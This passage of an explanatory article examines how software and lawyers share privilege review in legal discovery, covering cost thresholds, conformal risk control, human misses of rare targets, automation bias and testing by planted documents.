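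| The same, but the lawyer misses one privileged document in five | 8,986 |
| The same lawyer reads all 100,000 | 40,000 |

Referring the 7,000 documents to the lawyer is worthwhile only if the lawyer misses fewer than 39% of the privileged ones. At a higher miss rate, withholding them all unread would be cheaper.

The rule also depends on calibration. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. Here, a wrong estimate would be most dangerous in the largest group. If 0.3% of its 92,000 documents were privileged instead of 0.05%, the software would release 276 privileged documents that no lawyer had read. By the rule of three, lawyers would have to read about 1,500 documents from this group and find none privileged to show that the rate is below 0.2%.

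### Choosing which documents lawyers read

Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur (2018), in *Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege*, applied this reasoning to a full document review, which has to settle both relevance and privilege. The party gives its opponent the documents that are relevant and not privileged, lists the relevant privileged ones in a log, and keeps the irrelevant ones. Their method, MINECORE, has three steps:

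1. Two classifiers estimate the probability that each document is relevant and the probability that it is privileged. The software then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.
2. The software calculates how much a junior lawyer's relevance check would reduce the expected cost of each document, after paying for the check. Junior lawyers start with the largest saving and stop when the next check would save nothing.
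3. The software updates its estimates, and senior lawyers check privilege in the same way.

Three experts on document review, two of them lawyers, each supplied costs based on a real case they knew. All three estimated that a relevance check costs $1 and a privilege check $5, but they disagreed widely about the cost of errors. The range in the table below is based on their figures for a document that is certainly relevant.

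| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a privileged document | $600 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Logging a document that the party should have produced | $150 | $10 | $1 |
| Probability of privilege at which a senior lawyer should check | 0.8% to 97% | 5% to 50% | never |
| Median total cost with MINECORE | $73,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |
| Extra cost of using software alone | 29% | 2% | 0% |

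Expert 3 put the highest price on a disclosure, yet the method sent no documents to lawyers. Oard and colleagues explain this by saying that errors are cheap compared with review, but that is true of only one kind of error. Wrongly logging a document costs the party $1, so it makes no sense to pay $5 to check it. After the sanctions against Amazon, $1 looks too low for a party that wrongly logs thousands of documents.

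No public collection had labels for both relevance and privilege, so the researchers used Reuters news stories. They trained the classifiers on 23,149 stories and tested them on 199,328. In each of 120 pairs of news topics, one topic stood in for relevance and the other for privilege. With Expert 1's costs, MINECORE was cheaper than all six alternatives on every pair. It sent at most 9.5% of the documents for a relevance check and at most 4% for a privilege check. Having lawyers read everything was by far the most expensive option, at a median of $248,000.

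The comparison with software alone is the most informative, because that system used the same costs in its decisions. Four of the other alternatives did not use the costs when choosing which documents to review, and each had to review about the number that MINECORE had calculated was best for itself. Unsurprisingly, they did worse. The experiment also assumed that lawyers never make mistakes, and a news topic is probably easier to recognise than a privileged email.

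Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani, in *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, drop the assumption that lawyers make no errors. They compare the expected cost of the software's decision with the expected cost of the lawyer's, which includes the price of the review and the lawyer's own errors. Lawyers start with the documents where their review reduces the expected cost most, and stop when it no longer reduces it. The paper also suggests reading a little past that point, because people tend to underestimate costs they have not thought of.

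### Conformal risk control

A client who won't assign a value to a miss can cap the misses instead. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for choosing a threshold that keeps an average loss below a cap. The loss could be 1 for each privileged document the software releases unread and 0 for each one it stops. It could also be a fraction, so that releasing a memo about the defence counts for more than releasing a trivial one.

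The method needs *n* held-out cases that played no part in training. The developer makes the software more cautious until

(total loss on the held-out cases + *B*) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *B* is the largest possible loss on one case and *α* is the cap. Adding *B* amounts to assuming that the next case will go as badly as possible. With 200 privileged documents and a cap of 5%, the software may release at most nine of them, since (9 + 1) ÷ 201 is just under 5%.

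The Neyman-Pearson method allows only four misses, because it keeps the chosen threshold's true miss rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the conformal guarantee holds only on average, over both possible held-out sets and new cases. A threshold chosen so that the software misses exactly nine of the 200 will have a true miss rate above 5% about 45% of the time. But the conformal method can work with as few as 19 held-out privileged documents, while the Neyman-Pearson method needs at least 59.

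Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, using 1,000 images to set the threshold and 781 to check it. They set a 10% limit on the average share of each growth that the software left unmarked. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, this share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so it exceeded 10% in many splits.

An average loss of 10% doesn't limit the loss on any one image. The software could mark nine growths perfectly and miss the tenth completely. An average doesn't protect a particular group either, so a system that misses every email from one small law firm could still satisfy a 5% cap.

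The guarantee also requires the new cases to come from the same source as the held-out ones. When the sources differ, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which adds a penalty for the statistical distance between each held-out case and the new one. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. With 200 held-out documents, a distance of only 0.01 each raises the cap from 5% to 205%, which is useless because a miss rate can't exceed 100%. The real miss rate might hardly change, but the proof no longer shows that. If the developer knows how the mix of documents has changed, weighting the held-out cases to match can restore the guarantee, provided that similar documents are still as likely to be privileged as before.

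The loss must also never rise as the software becomes more cautious. The number of misses meets this condition, but total cost doesn't, because extra caution adds false alarms. If the method is applied directly to a loss that can rise, that loss can far exceed the cap. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such losses.

### Do people catch rare cases?

The conformal guarantee covers only the documents that the software releases unread. For the rest, the client depends on the lawyers, who would have to find 140 privileged documents among 7,000.

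People searching images miss targets more often when targets are rare. In a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches of baggage scans and medical images. Some of the misses may be hasty responses that people would correct if they had the chance.

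Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers mixed into their normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common. The effect may be even stronger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game that involved spotting illegal items found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

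Telling people that a miss is serious may not be enough to prevent it. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but performance depended more on how often a target appeared than on its reward. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, which instructions alone are unlikely to prevent.

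Reading documents may be different. Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, had people judge the same documents mixed in with different sets of other documents. People called 54% of them relevant when the other documents were a random selection or ones the software was unsure about, but only 42% when the others were those the software rated most relevant. Seeing fewer relevant documents apparently made people more willing to call a document relevant, the opposite of what the visual experiments would predict. The study didn't involve privilege, so lawyers' miss rates on rare privileged documents remain uncertain. A miss rate of 30% would still make referral worthwhile in the example, where the limit is 39%, but not by much.

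### When people defer to the software

Lawyers who see the software's assessment may also stop relying on their own judgment. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem the system didn't flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and doctors would probably reject a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. But one that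 erred less often might earn more trust, and its rare errors could then be harder to notice.

Other studies have similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial that found the same bias in physicians who used a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

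The size of the effect varies a lot. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the general public identified aircraft, saw advice and could then change their answers. Automation bias occurred in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These figures are not directly comparable with the radiologists' results, but committing to an answer first may have reduced the bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it. It adds that explanations can increase over-reliance, although they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

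A privilege tool could therefore hide its opinion until the lawyer has recorded a decision, then point to the passage that might be privileged. Showing a "probably harmless" label from the start is riskier. If lawyers followed wrong labels as often as even the very experienced radiologists did, they would miss more than half of the privileged documents with that label. Withholding the whole group unread would then cost less.

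People can also trust the software too little, like the physicians in the NOHARM study who ignored good suggestions or security analysts with alarm fatigue.

### Testing the software and the people together

Testing the software and the lawyers separately can be misleading. Suppose the software refers 95% of privileged documents to lawyers, who recognize 80% of those as privileged. Out of 100 privileged documents, the software releases five and the lawyers release 19 more, so the combined recall is 76%. Recall could be even lower in practice, because the lawyers may have scored 80% on easier documents than the doubtful ones the software refers.

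A law firm can measure the combined recall by planting documents it knows are privileged. It should add them before the software runs, remove anything that marks them as a test, and record whether each one is released or withheld. The firm should also record whether the software or the lawyers missed each released document, since changing the threshold won't prevent the lawyers' mistakes. To rule out a miss rate above 5% for the whole process, it again needs at least 59 planted documents and no misses.

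Airports already do something similar. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake images of guns or explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have found one. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

Planting targets can also improve performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a rare letter among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding known targets with feedback raised the share of real targets found from 68% to 76%, with no significant change in false alarms. When students searched for two letters and the researchers planted only one, the students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested this was because they looked first at shapes resembling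 the letter they had seen most often, and didn't inspect more shapes.

The choice of planted documents therefore matters. If a firm plants only emails from well-known law firms, its lawyers may get better at spotting those but not at spotting a paragraph of legal advice in a long business memo. The firm should plant the kinds of document that would do the most damage if released and those that the software tends to miss. It should also keep reading random samples of released documents to find kinds that nobody thought to plant.

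Planting documents also changes the conditions of the test. If the software referred all 59 planted documents, the share of privileged documents in the lawyers' queue would rise from 2% to 2.8%, which might make the lawyers slightly more alert than usual. Planting documents throughout the review would keep the conditions the same. The firm must then remove every planted document before production, including those that both the software and the lawyers cleared, or it could disclose privileged material.
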